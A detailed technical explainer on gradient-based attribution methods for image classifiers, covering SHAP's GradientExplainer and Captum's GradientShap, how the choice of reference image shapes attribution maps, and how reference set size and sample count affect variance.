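In the Keras version, the user first runs all the images through the lower part of the network and passes the activations to GradientExplainer. The upper part then acts as a complete model with the activations as its features, so the formula for expected gradients applies unchanged. The sum of the attributions over all 401,408 activations converges to the difference between the image's probability and the average probability over the references.

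The PyTorch code blends the photographs themselves, runs each blend through the lower layers and takes the gradient with respect to the activations entering the chosen layer. It then multiplies the gradient by those activations, without subtracting the reference's activations, and averages the products over the blends.

The consequence appears even in a model with one feature. If the lower and upper parts both pass their input on unchanged, then f(x) = x, and moving from the reference 1 to the input 2 raises the output by 1. The gradient is always 1, and the activation at the blend is 1 + α, which averages 1.5 over the path. As the program takes more samples, the attribution therefore converges to 1.5 rather than 1. If the reference is also 2, the attribution is 2, although the output has not changed. An explained photograph that the program pairs with itself therefore still contributes to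 the PyTorch notebook's maps.

If the layers above the chosen one had no bias terms, the attributions would add up to the average logit over all the blends, because a network with only weights, ReLUs and max pooling doubles its output when its input doubles. VGG16 has biases, so even this equality is not exact. The maps may still show which activations matter, but they do not divide up f(x) minus the average output over the references. Users of a later release can test whether this still applies by raising the sample count and seeing if the attributions' sum approaches that difference. For attributions to pixels, the PyTorch code does multiply by x − x′, so completeness holds in the limit of many samples.

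### Local smoothing and SmoothGrad

The gradient of an image classifier can vary a lot between nearly identical images, which makes gradient maps look noisy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the gradient over many copies of the image, each with different random noise. DEEL-AI's documentation gives the formula as E[∇f(x + ε)], where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

GradientExplainer's `local_smoothing` option sets σ. The TensorFlow loop adds new noise to the explained input for every sample and uses the noisy input in both the blend and the difference, which changes expected gradients to

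E[ (xᵢ + εᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x + ε − x′)) ].

Fixing α at 1 and leaving out the multiplication gives SmoothGrad. Setting σ to zero gives expected gradients, and also using a single reference gives integrated gradients. The combined method smooths less than SmoothGrad with the same σ because blending also scales down the noise. The noise's standard deviation at position α is ασ, falling to zero at the reference.

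Smoothing also changes the sum of the attributions, which now converges to the average output over noisy copies of the image minus the average output over the references. For f(x) = x² with reference 0, input 1 and σ = 0.5, the attribution converges to 1 + σ² = 1.25, although f(1) = 1. A completeness check with smoothing on therefore has to average f over noisy inputs too, or an error will remain however many samples are used.

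The PyTorch notebook repeats its explanation with `local_smoothing=0.5`. The notebook has already divided the pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.225, so this corresponds to noise of roughly 29 brightness levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. According to SHAP, smoothing can better capture correlated regions of an image. The notebook supports this with maps of the same two photographs but includes no measurements.

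### When the limit equals the SHAP values

GradientExplainer's results are described as estimated SHAP values. With enough samples, the random error disappears and the results converge to the average of integrated gradients, which can differ from the SHAP values. SHAP's documentation calls the values from integrated gradients "a bit different" from SHAP values and presents averaging over references as an adaptation to bring them closer. Chen and colleagues, who include the SHAP library's creator, Scott Lundberg, write that Aumann-Shapley values "fundamentally differ" from the SHAP values they want.

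Their theorem shows that SHAP values for a reference set are the average of the Shapley values computed for each reference separately, provided that the program fills in unknown features from the reference regardless of the known ones. They describe this as very close to the "Random Baseline Shapley" of Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi. Expected gradients averages over the references in the same way. The two methods can therefore differ only in how they divide credit among the features for a single reference, and averaging over more references does not address that difference.

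For f = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients uses the straight path on which both features equal α, as α goes from 0 to 1. The derivatives along this path are 2α² and α², which average 2/3 and 1/3, so x₁ gets twice as much credit as x₂. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the output stays at zero unless both change. With the reference (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so both methods give it all the credit.

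| Reference set | Expected gradients (x₁, x₂) | SHAP values (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| both | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/4, 3/4 |

Adding the second reference reverses the ranking of the features under expected gradients, although the model and the input are the same. With both references, the two methods' attributions would also differ however many samples were used.

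Adding a second reference also changes the attributions for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). With the reference (0, 0) alone, integrated gradients gave 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while the Shapley value gave 1/2 to each. The second reference is (2, 0). Along its path, x₂ is the smaller feature for the first half and raises the output from 0 to 1.5. Then x₁ is smaller and lowers the output to 1. Integrated gradients therefore assigns −0.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂, and the Shapley values for this reference are the same. Averaging over the two references gives x₁ and x₂ expected gradients of 0.25 and 0.75, but SHAP values of 0 and 1.

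The methods agree for every input and every reference if f is a sum of functions of one feature, such as x₁³, and products in which no feature appears more than once, such as x₁x₂x₃. For a function of one feature, both methods credit that feature with the whole change. A product can be expanded by writing each feature as its reference value plus a change dᵢ. A term that contains k different changes, such as d₁d₂, grows as αᵏ along the straight path, and integrated gradients splits it equally among the k features. The Shapley value does the same, because the term appears only when the last of the k features switches to its new value, and each feature is last in the same number of orderings.

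These are the only polynomials for which the two methods always agree. For a term d₁ᵃd₂ᵇ, integrated gradients gives x₁ the fraction a/(a + b) and the Shapley value gives it 1/2, so the exponents have to be equal. Even with equal exponents above 1, agreement depends on the reference. For x₁²x₂², the methods agree when the reference is (0, 0), but when it is (0, 1) the expansion contains 2d₁²d₂, which they split differently. The same argument works for more than two features.

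A network of ReLUs and max pooling is piecewise linear rather than polynomial, and the methods agree whenever all the mixtures of the image and the reference lie on the same linear piece. Two different photographs would almost certainly not meet this condition in VGG16, because many ReLUs switch on or off between them. The results can still coincide for a particular image and reference set, as they did for min(x₁, x₂) with the reference (2, 0), but the method doesn't guarantee it.

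The two calculations also run the network on different kinds of artificial images. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, compare attribution methods for banks' loss forecasts. They point out that the Shapley value needs every hybrid of the old and new inputs to make sense, whereas integrated gradients needs only the points on the straight line between them to do so. With photographs, a hybrid is a patchwork of pixels from two pictures, and a point on the line looks like a double exposure. VGG16 was trained on neither, so this difference is no reason to prefer either method. The practical reason to accept expected gradients is that exact Shapley values take too much computation for images.

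### Captum's GradientShap

Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, has a GradientShap class based on SHAP's implementation. The class picks a random reference and a random point between it and the input, computes the gradient at that point, and multiplies the gradient by the input minus the reference. It can also add noise to the input, but adds none by default.

The main difference is the default number of samples, which is 5 in Captum and 200 in SHAP. Standard error falls with the square root of the sample count, so with the same model and references, Captum's default gives about √40, or 6.3, times SHAP's standard error. Captum's usage example supplies 20 references, so 5 samples leave at least 15 unused. Someone who switches between the libraries without changing the defaults could easily mistake the change in noise for a difference between the methods.

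Captum can also return the completeness gap, but it computes one per sample. As the run with four samples showed, a single sample can miss the required total by a wide margin even if the code is correct. The gaps are informative only when averaged over many samples.

Captum has a separate class for inner layers, LayerGradientShap. It blends the images, as SHAP's PyTorch code does, but multiplies the gradient by the difference between the layer's activations at the image and at the reference. An image paired with itself therefore correctly contributes nothing. Completeness can still fail, because a straight line between two images is generally a curve in the layer's activations. Suppose the lower part of a network computes h = x² and the upper part computes h², with the reference 0 and the input 1. At position α on the line between the inputs, h is α² and the upper part's gradient is 2α²,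 which averages 2/3. The activation difference is 1, so the attribution is 2/3, although the output rises by 1. Blending the activations instead, as the Keras notebook does, gives an average gradient of 1 and the correct total.

According to Captum, GradientShap approximates SHAP values assuming that the features are independent and that "the explanation model is linear". The independence assumption justifies filling in unknown pixels from an arbitrary reference, but it is false for photographs.

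Captum's linearity assumption is harder to interpret. In Lundberg and Lee's terminology, the explanation model is the sum of the attributions, so it is linear for every additive attribution method. Read literally, the assumption therefore does not restrict the network. The function x₁²x₂ with the single reference (0, 0) meets both of Captum's conditions, since features that never vary are trivially independent, but GradientShap converges to 2/3 and 1/3 where the SHAP values are 1/2 and 1/2. If Captum means that the network itself must be linear, the two assumptions are sufficient. In that case, however, the gradient is the same everywhere, and a program could compute the SHAP values from one gradient and the average reference without sampling any paths.

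## Changing the reference image on Inception V4

The GoogLeNet maps and the VGG16 notebook differ in network and photographs as well as reference, so comparing them would reveal little about the effect of the reference. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) kept the network fixed and changed only the reference. They used Inception V4, a convolutional network that correctly labels more than 80% of ImageNet validation images. All three had worked on the paper that introduced expected gradients, one of the methods they compared.

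They began with attribution maps for four photographs, using integrated gradients with 500 steps. For each pixel, they summed the attributions across the three colour channels and plotted the absolute value, so the maps do not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Some of the results looked odd. The map for a goldfinch highlighted the green background, and the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale.

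### Why the reference colour gets zero

With a black reference, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for the black parts of the whale, so they cannot appear in the map even if the network's score depends on them. A pixel that nearly matches the reference also gets a small attribution unless its gradient is large.

The missing credit goes to other pixels, because the attributions must still add up to f(x) − f(x′). Consider a model with two pixels, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂), where 0 is black and 1 is white. The output is highest when the first pixel is white and the second is black, so the model is a crude detector for the border between a killer whale's white and black patches. At the input (1, 0) the output is 1, and integrated gradients gives these attributions:

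| Reference | f(x′) | Attribution of x₁ (white) | Attribution of x₂ (black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Opposite colours (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The border depends on both pixels, but the white pixel gets all the attribution with a black reference, and the black pixel gets it all with a white one. Completeness holds in every row, so checking the sum would not detect the problem.

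Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example of the same effect. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0. With an all-zero reference, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero, although that reading would be fatal. Their interactive figure lets readers pick any colour from a photograph as the reference. Pixels of that colour then disappear from the map, even if they belong to the main object.

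### What each alternative treats as absence

All single-colour references have this problem, so Sturmfels and colleagues tried references that vary from pixel to pixel. The most direct solution is the image that differs most from the photograph within the valid range of pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, this means replacing every value above 0.5 with 0 and every value below 0.5 with 1. Each xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then at least 0.5 in size, so no pixel gets an attribution of zero merely because it matches the reference.

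The resulting reference is a high-contrast negative of the photograph, in which the object's outline is often still visible. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that it contains a lot of information about the image, so the map no longer compares the image with a lack of information. The abrupt switch at 0.5 is also a problem, because two neighbouring grey pixels with values of 0.49 and 0.51 get references of 1 and 0, and so differ from them by −0.51 and 0.51. If their gradients are similar, the two pixels get attributions of opposite sign although they look the same.

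When the reference is a blurred copy of the photograph, missing information is represented by lost detail. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi used blurring to delete parts of an image in 2017, and Sturmfels and colleagues find it an intuitive way to represent missing information. But blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so such pixels get little credit. The middle of a clear sky or of a whale's black back almost disappears from the map, whatever its colour, while edges and fine texture stand out. The width of the blur determines how large a uniform area has to be before its middle disappears.

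This bias can make a map misleading. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) explains a classifier that separates apples from oranges. Both fruits are round, so the researchers expected the classifier to rely on colour. Maps with a blurred reference mostly highlighted the edges of the fruit, which would suggest that the classifier relied on shape. The researchers did not verify what it used, but blurring would favour the edges either way.

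In a uniform noise reference, every pixel value is random, with all valid values equally likely. This represents absence as having no information about a pixel's value, including how it relates to neighbouring pixels. About one value in ten will fall within 0.05 of the photograph's own value by chance, and those pixels receive little attribution, which leaves random specks in the map. Averaging over many noise images removes the specks.

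Averaging over references can still leave a pixel with zero attribution because of its colour. For a linear model, averaging integrated gradients over many references gives the same result as using their average as the reference. Uniform noise averages to mid-grey, so a mid-grey pixel gets zero, just as a black pixel does with a black reference. In a nonlinear network, the two calculations can differ, and a mid-grey pixel can get a nonzero attribution.

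Gaussian noise centred on the photograph treats absence as uncertainty about the exact value of each pixel. The reference is x′ = x + ε, where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ, and expected gradients becomes

E[ −εᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + (1 − α)ε) ].

The formula in the article lacks the minus sign, but this does not affect a map of absolute values. If f is linear, the gradient is constant, so positive and negative noise cancel out and every attribution converges to zero. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the average output for noisy copies of it. They therefore reflect what the noise changes, which may be very different from what raised the score above that of an uninformative image.

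Sturmfels and colleagues keep the noisy values within the valid range, which partly changes this result. A white pixel can only get darker, so its noise no longer averages zero and the pixel can receive credit even in a linear model. As σ increases, the reference approaches uniform noise.

They also compare expected gradients with Gaussian references to the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies the gradient by the noisy image. Expected gradients multiplies the gradient by the noise alone, and samples points along the path between the noisy reference and the photograph. They suggest, without testing it, that SmoothGrad's maps look smooth because independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can't use one pixel in place of its neighbours.

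When the references are photographs from the training set, absence means not knowing which image the network received. This requires no new assumption about pixels, because supervised learning already assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution. Each photograph also keeps the correlations between neighbouring pixels, which noise destroys. However, the attributions converge more slowly than with a single reference and depend on the mix of photographs in the training set.

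Shih and colleagues doubt that training images solve the problem. Objects appear in different places across photographs, so the average photograph often resembles a single-colour image. This objection is serious for a linear model, where only the average matters, but weaker for Inception V4, because expected gradients follows a separate path from each photograph and a nonlinear network can respond differently along each one.

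Erion and colleagues compared integrated gradients and expected gradients on photographs with black areas, also using Inception V4. They used a black reference for integrated gradients, training images for expected gradients, and 200 gradient evaluations for each. Integrated gradients gave black pixels no credit, as it would with any network. Expected gradients gave them some credit, but a few example images can't establish whether the amount was right.

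### Which references did best when pixels were removed

To test the maps quantitatively, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's logit for the correct class fell. If a map identifies the pixels that raise the logit most, removing them should lower it quickly. They used 1,000 correctly classified test images and 500 samples for each method, and compared the results with those from a random ranking of pixels.

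Sturmfels and colleagues removed pixels by replacing their values with the mean in one version of the test and with values from a blurred copy of the image in the other. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other references in both versions. The blurred reference did as well as these two when the test also used blurring.

They then tested removing a whole region, because the neighbours of a removed pixel still reveal a lot about its original value. They drew a box around each map's centre of mass and replaced everything inside, again with either the mean or a blur. All the references performed about equally well, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. This is probably because photographers usually place the object in the middle of the picture, where a random map's centre of mass also tends to be.

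Sturmfels and colleagues report these results as curves, without numerical scores or a measure of uncertainty. They set the width of the blur to 20 and the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise to 1, and describe these choices as somewhat arbitrary. They also use 500 samples throughout, which favours single references because these need fewer samples to converge. Training images did well despite this disadvantage, which is some evidence in their favour.

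### The test needs its own replacement value

The blurred reference's success on the blur test is easy to explain for a linear model. Replacing feature i with a value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. Integrated gradients attributes exactly this amount to the feature when r is the reference. The test therefore gives the best possible score to a map whose reference matches the test's replacement values.

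For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂, with average feature values of (0, 4). The input (1, 5) gives an output of 8. With an all-zero reference, the attributions are 3 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first. With the average as the reference, they are 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. The table shows the output after replacing only the top-ranked feature. A lower output is better.

| Reference used for the ranking | Feature replaced first | Output when the test replaces it with 0 | Output when the test replaces it with its average |
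|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | x₂ | 3 | 7 |
| Average values | x₁ | 5 | 5 |

Each reference scores best when the test replaces pixels with that reference's own values. Choosing the replacement values is the same problem as choosing a reference for the map, so the test cannot show which reference is right. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether a uniform noise reference would do better if the test also replaced pixels with uniform noise, but they leave the question open. In a linear model with enough samples, that reference would get the best possible score.

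Deep networks are less predictable, but Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to the Baseline* that the replacement value matters for them too. Their study, dated June 2024 and released in December 2025, used ResNet50, another convolutional ImageNet classifier. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods by a deletion test on over 2,000 validation images, with 11 kinds of replacement, including black, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled spatial frequencies. The ranking changed substantially with the replacement, and the researchers warn that someone could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. They plot the changes but do not give correlations between the rankings, so it is hard to tell how far a typical method moved.

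The reverse test, *insertion*, starts with an image of only replacement values and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. A good ranking should raise the score quickly. Over 14,000 explanations, its rankings were much more stable than the deletion test's. But Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, which they identified by comparing the network's internal activations with those of the nearest training image. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly normal. Insertion may therefore be stable only because it gives high scores to any method that quickly makes an artificial image resemble the training data.

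They obtained similar results on a vision transformer, using 6,000 explanations and nine replacements. Deletion was just as unreliable, and insertion was less stable than on ResNet50. Earlier researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make rankings more consistent. When Picard and colleagues tried this on ResNet50 with 12 methods and 10 replacements, the ranking still depended on the replacement.

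Picard and colleagues also present a proof for linear models. If the deletion test uses zeros, the best rankings come from gradient times input, integrated gradients and two methods that measure the effect of masking features. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best. This result has a sign error. The noise averages 0.5, so it raises the output by half the feature's weight on average. In the example above, adding noise to x₁ raises the output from 8 to an average of 9.5, while adding it to x₂ raises the average only to 8.5. The lowest score therefore comes from starting with the smallest weight, which is the reverse of the gradient's ranking. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights when the test adds noise, but on weight times value when it uses zeros.

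Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement should remove the information in the pixels while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. None of the 11 replacements did both. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data.

Filling the gap with realistic pixels from an image generator does not solve the problem either. If a classifier identifies a husky by the snow behind it, the generator may replace the snow with more snow. The score then stays high, so the snow wrongly appears not to matter.

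Picard and colleagues propose their own replacement image, which makes all the activations entering the network's last layer zero, so that only that layer's bias terms determine the logits. They search for this image by optimisation, keeping each spatial frequency at its average strength in the dataset. It balanced removing information and looking normal better than the other replacements did. However, the image differs from network to network, and the search may not find the best one. They used it to test attribution maps, not as a reference for integrated gradients.

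Another approach is to remove the highest-ranked pixels from the training images as well, retrain the network and measure how much accuracy it loses. The retrained network is then familiar with images that have missing pixels. But Sturmfels and colleagues explain that retraining can fail when features are correlated. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution method gives all the credit to that feature. Without it, the retrained model uses the second feature and stays accurate, which makes the correct attribution look wrong.

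Judging maps by eye is no more reliable. A map can highlight the object a person expects while the network relies on something else, as Sturmfels and colleagues show with altered handwritten digits. Neither inspection nor removal can establish which reference gives the most accurate map without knowledge of what the network uses.

### Smaller effects at inner layers

Changing the reference doesn't always change the result much. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a concept, such as stripes, contributes to a class score, such as zebra. It applies integrated gradients to a layer's activations rather than to pixels, then weights the attributions by how strongly each grid of activations responds to example images of the concept. Finally, it adds up the weighted attributions in the part of the photograph where the concept appears, which gives one number between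 0 and 1 for each photograph and concept.

Their standard reference sets all the layer's activations to zero. They compared it with the average activations over a set of random images, and with Gaussian noise around that average. They used seven layers in each of three networks and five pairs of concepts and classes, with 200 photographs per pair. The table gives the average absolute difference from the results with the zero reference, followed by the rank correlation, which is 1 if the photographs rank in the same order with both references.

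| Network | Average activations: difference | Average activations: rank correlation | Noise: difference | Noise: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.0157 | 0.980 | 0.0272 | 0.969 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.0168 | 0.988 | 0.0091 | 0.980 |
| VGG16 | 0.0090 | 0.987 | 0.0233 | 0.977 |

The average difference grew towards the output, rising between the earliest and latest of the seven layers from 0.0046 to 0.0273 with average activations and from 0.0079 to 0.0469 with noise. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to larger concept scores in later layers. The rank correlations stayed above 0.96 throughout, and they conclude that their method is largely robust to reasonable choices of reference.

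This is good evidence for concept scores but weaker evidence for pixel maps. Adding up the attributions hides any shift of credit between positions. The method also discards negative attributions and rescales the rest, so that they always add up to 1 for the class whose logit rises most from the reference to the image. This removes one way references can differ. Zero may also be a more natural reference inside a network, because an activation of zero after a ReLU means that the filter did not respond at that position, whereas a black pixel in a photograph may well be part of an object.

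### The reference as part of the question

If no test can identify the correct reference, one explanation is that each reference corresponds to a different question. Mamalakis and colleagues (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, make this case for climate science, where networks often predict a quantity such as temperature rather than a class. They argue that attribution is an ill-defined task until someone chooses a reference, even for very simple models. In their view, published applications of attribution methods to the geosciences had overlooked how strongly the results depend on this choice.

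Even a linear model shows the effect. Suppose a seasonal forecast of air temperature includes the term 0.5 × sea temperature, and the sea is at 28 °C this year. If the long-term average is 27 °C, the sea contributes 0.5 degrees to the difference between this forecast and the forecast for an average year. If the sea was at 30 °C last year, it contributes −1 degree to the difference from last year's forecast. Both contributions are correct, although the sea makes the forecast warmer relative to an average year and cooler relative to last year. A reference of 0 °C gives a contribution of 14 degrees, but few forecasters would want a comparison with a sea at 0 °C.

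Mamalakis and colleagues describe the average input as a reference that scientists typically find very informative. It helps explain why a prediction differs from the one for average conditions, which is useful for understanding an unusual season.

The same idea applies to classifiers when someone wants to know why an image belongs to one class and not another. A round shape could reasonably help explain why an image is classified as an apple, but it shouldn't help explain why it is classified as an apple and not an orange, because oranges are round too. Shih and colleagues point out that subtracting the orange score from the apple score while keeping an all-zero reference often doesn't help. The orange score is likely to stay near zero all the way from the black image to the apple, so its attributions are also near zero and subtracting them changes almost nothing.

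They change the reference instead. The ideal reference for this question is the most similar realistic image that the classifier would label as an orange. They express this as finding the image x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′) − log R(x′) − log S(x′),

where R(x′) is the probability that x′ is a realistic image and S(x′) is the classifier's probability for the target class. The three terms keep the reference close to the original, realistic and in the right class.

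To find such images, Shih and colleagues use a *generative adversarial network*, which trains an image generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Their method, GANMEX, adds the classifier being explained to this training, so the generator learns to produce images which that classifier assigns to the target class. To explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, GANMEX keeps the C-shaped part that the two digits share, erases the top right of the 0 and closes the lower loop. The attributions then concentrate on the strokes that changed.

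GANMEX deliberately uses the fact that pixels matching the reference get no credit, which is also what makes a black reference misleading. With a good reference from the target class, these pixels are the ones the two classes have in common, and they should get no credit when the question is what distinguishes the two classes.

The main numerical test used images with an object pasted onto a background scene, where every combination of object and scene was a separate class. If two classes differ only in the object or only in the scene, the attributions should fall on the part that differs. Shih and colleagues divided the average size of the attributions in the shared part by their average size in the part that differed. Lower is better, and a value below 1 means that the attributions were larger on average in the part that differed.

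| What differs between the classes | All zeros | Nearest training image of the target class | Expected gradients with target-class images | GANMEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.711 | 0.850 | 0.610 | 0.459 |
| Scene | 2.440 | 1.254 | 1.074 | 1.027 |

GANMEX did best in both cases, but when only the scene differed, its maps still attributed slightly more per pixel to the shared object. The test also favours GANMEX somewhat, because a generator that leaves the shared part unchanged forces the attributions there to zero, however the network uses those pixels. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the generated images suit the question as references than that the maps describe the network accurately.

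The method also requires a generator trained with each classifier. According to Shih and colleagues, the results depend on the number of classes, the number of images per class, the image size and the difficulty of the task. They leave open how to use the method with many classes to explain why an image belongs to one class rather than any of the others.

### A mean state that never occurs

A reference chosen to fit a known question may still be unusable. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a submitted manuscript, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) agree that an explicit reference helpfully makes clear what the explanation is about. But they object that a mean state may never occur, which can be a problem for a model trained only on realistic states.

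They studied the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection that researchers often use to study chaos in weather. Its state consists of three numbers x, y and z, which here are separate variables and not inputs and references. They change over time according to

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The state circles one of two lobes and switches between them at irregular intervals. Higgs and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. They then applied integrated gradients with the mean state as the reference.

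The mean state is a strange choice because a chaotic trajectory never passes through it. Changing the signs of both x and y leaves the equations the same, so the two lobes are mirror images and the long-run averages of x and y are zero. If x and y were ever both exactly zero, the first two equations would keep them there and z would shrink towards zero, so the system would stop circling and never switch lobes again. The network's accuracy on real states therefore doesn't guarantee that its output at the mean state is sensible.

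An all-zero reference in the original units is no better, because the system never reaches that state either. Standardising the inputs subtracts the mean from each, so zero becomes the mean state again. Higgs and colleagues suggest using the climatological mean for the same day of the year, another forecast or another member of a set of forecasts, depending on the purpose of the explanation. Another forecast would be a physically plausible state, although the states along the straight line to it might not be. Higgs and colleagues did not compare these alternatives on the Lorenz system, so their objection to the mean state rests on its properties, not on evidence that it gave worse attributions.

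The average of many photographs raises the same difficulty, since it is a nearly uniform blur unlike any picture in the training set. Using individual photographs as references avoids this because each is a real image.

### The case for one neutral reference

Those who prefer a single neutral reference can reply that pixels matching the reference are meant to receive zero attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues note that Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this property when they introduced integrated gradients. The reference defines what absence means, so a pixel that matches it counts as absent and should receive no credit. A single neutral reference also has the practical advantage that every image is compared with the same reference.

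This reply is convincing when the data have a natural value for absence, as in a scan of a handwritten digit, where zero means no ink. In a photograph of a killer whale, however, black is the colour of the animal, and defining black as absence does not change how the network uses it.

A single-colour image may not be neutral for the network either. Picard and colleagues ran ResNet50 on images made entirely of replacement values, and it assigned some of them to a class with high confidence. Sundararajan and colleagues justified the black image partly by its near-zero probability for the class they were explaining. But with 1,000 classes, an image can have a near-zero probability for almost all of them and still have a high probability for one. Checking that a reference is neutral therefore requires running the network on it and looking at the probabilities of all the classes, not just the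 one being explained.

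## How many reference images are needed

The number of training images used as references varies. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size* that SHAP's documentation suggests 100 random training examples, but that published studies have used other numbers. SHAP's VGG16 notebook uses 50 photographs.

GradientExplainer users must choose two numbers. The size of the reference set, B, determines how well the set represents the population of images it came from. The sample count, n, determines how accurately the program estimates the average over that set. If either number is too small, increasing the other can't remove the resulting error.

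### What a small set misses

According to *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), a random sample of the training data can omit less common feature values. If 1% of the training examples have some property, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The 50 photographs in the VGG16 notebook can cover at most 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The first 100 training examples, a common choice in SHAP tutorials, could all belong to one class if the file is sorted by class. The same paper treats this choice as no more arbitrary than 100 random examples, which is too generous for a sorted file.

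A small sample count also weights the references unevenly. With 50 references and 200 draws, each reference comes up four times on average, but some come up more often than others, and about one never comes up. More draws would even this out, but they would not add classes missing from the reference set.

### The variance of one attribution

To see how the two errors combine, consider the attribution of a single feature. Each draw gives the value

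G = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)),

and averaging G over α gives the integrated gradients for the reference x′. Let V_b be the variance of integrated gradients between references in the population. Let V_w be the variance of G along the path from one reference, averaged over references.

Both can be calculated for the earlier example f = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), if the references (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely. For x₁, integrated gradients gives 2/3 with (0, 0) and 0 with (1, 0), so V_b = 1/9. Along the path from (0, 0), G equals 2α², which has a variance of 16/45. Along the path from (1, 0), G is always zero, so V_w is the average of the two variances, 8/45. A single draw therefore has a variance of 1/9 + 8/45 ≈ 0.29, and an average of four draws has a standard deviation of about 0.27. The earlier run with four samples was lucky to come within 0.04 of the exact value of 1/3.

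Suppose someone picks B references independently from a large population, and GradientExplainer makes n independent draws from them. If the program could average over the set exactly, the only error would come from the choice of references. That error would have variance V_b/B, where V_b is the variance of the value from a single reference.

The n draws add a second error around the set's exact average, equal to the variance of one draw divided by n. One draw varies partly because α is random, which contributes V_w on average. It also varies because the references in the set differ from each other. This contributes slightly less than V_b, because the references are on average closer to their own mean than to the population's. The expected variance within a set of B references is (1 − 1/B)V_b. Since the draws are correct on average for any set, the two errors are uncorrelated and their variances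 add up:

Variance = V_b/B + [(1 − 1/B)V_b + V_w]/n.

The table shows the result for V_b = 4 and V_w = 12, which are made-up values.

| References (B) | Draws (n) | Variance from the choice of set | Variance from the draws | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 400 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.35 |
| 50 | unlimited | 0.080 | 0 | 0.28 |
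| unlimited | 200 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.200 | 3.160 | 1.83 |

Doubling either the number of references or the number of draws reduces the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.35. With 50 references, however, no number of draws can bring it below 0.28. The last row uses 5 draws, the default in Captum's *GradientShap*. Nearly all the variance there comes from the draws, so adding references would hardly help.

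Doubling n doubles the number of gradients to compute, while doubling B leaves it unchanged. The usual reason for keeping the reference set small applies to other explainers. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* explains that Kernel SHAP, for example, runs the model at least once for every pairing of a reference and a sampled group of features. GradientExplainer is limited mainly by memory. Ten thousand colour images of 224×224 pixels take up about 6 GB as 32-bit numbers, so a set of several thousand is often practical.

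An attribution map has a separate V_b and V_w for every pixel, but the errors at different pixels are related because every pixel uses the same references. If the set contains too many pictures with a bright sky, the attributions in the upper part of the map may shift together. The error can therefore look like a meaningful pattern rather than random specks.

### Set size in a model of hospital deaths

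Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of set size on 44,918 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Of these admissions, 3,958 ended in the patient's death. They trained a small fully connected network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, to predict death using 70% of the admissions, and explained its predictions for the other 13,476. The results cover 21 variables, including age, heart rate and platelet count.

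They used SHAP's DeepExplainer, which implements DeepSHAP, not GradientExplainer. DeepExplainer averages over every reference in the set and makes no random draws, so all the variation they measured came from the choice of set. This variation corresponds to the term V_b/B, with DeepLIFT's attributions in place of integrated gradients.

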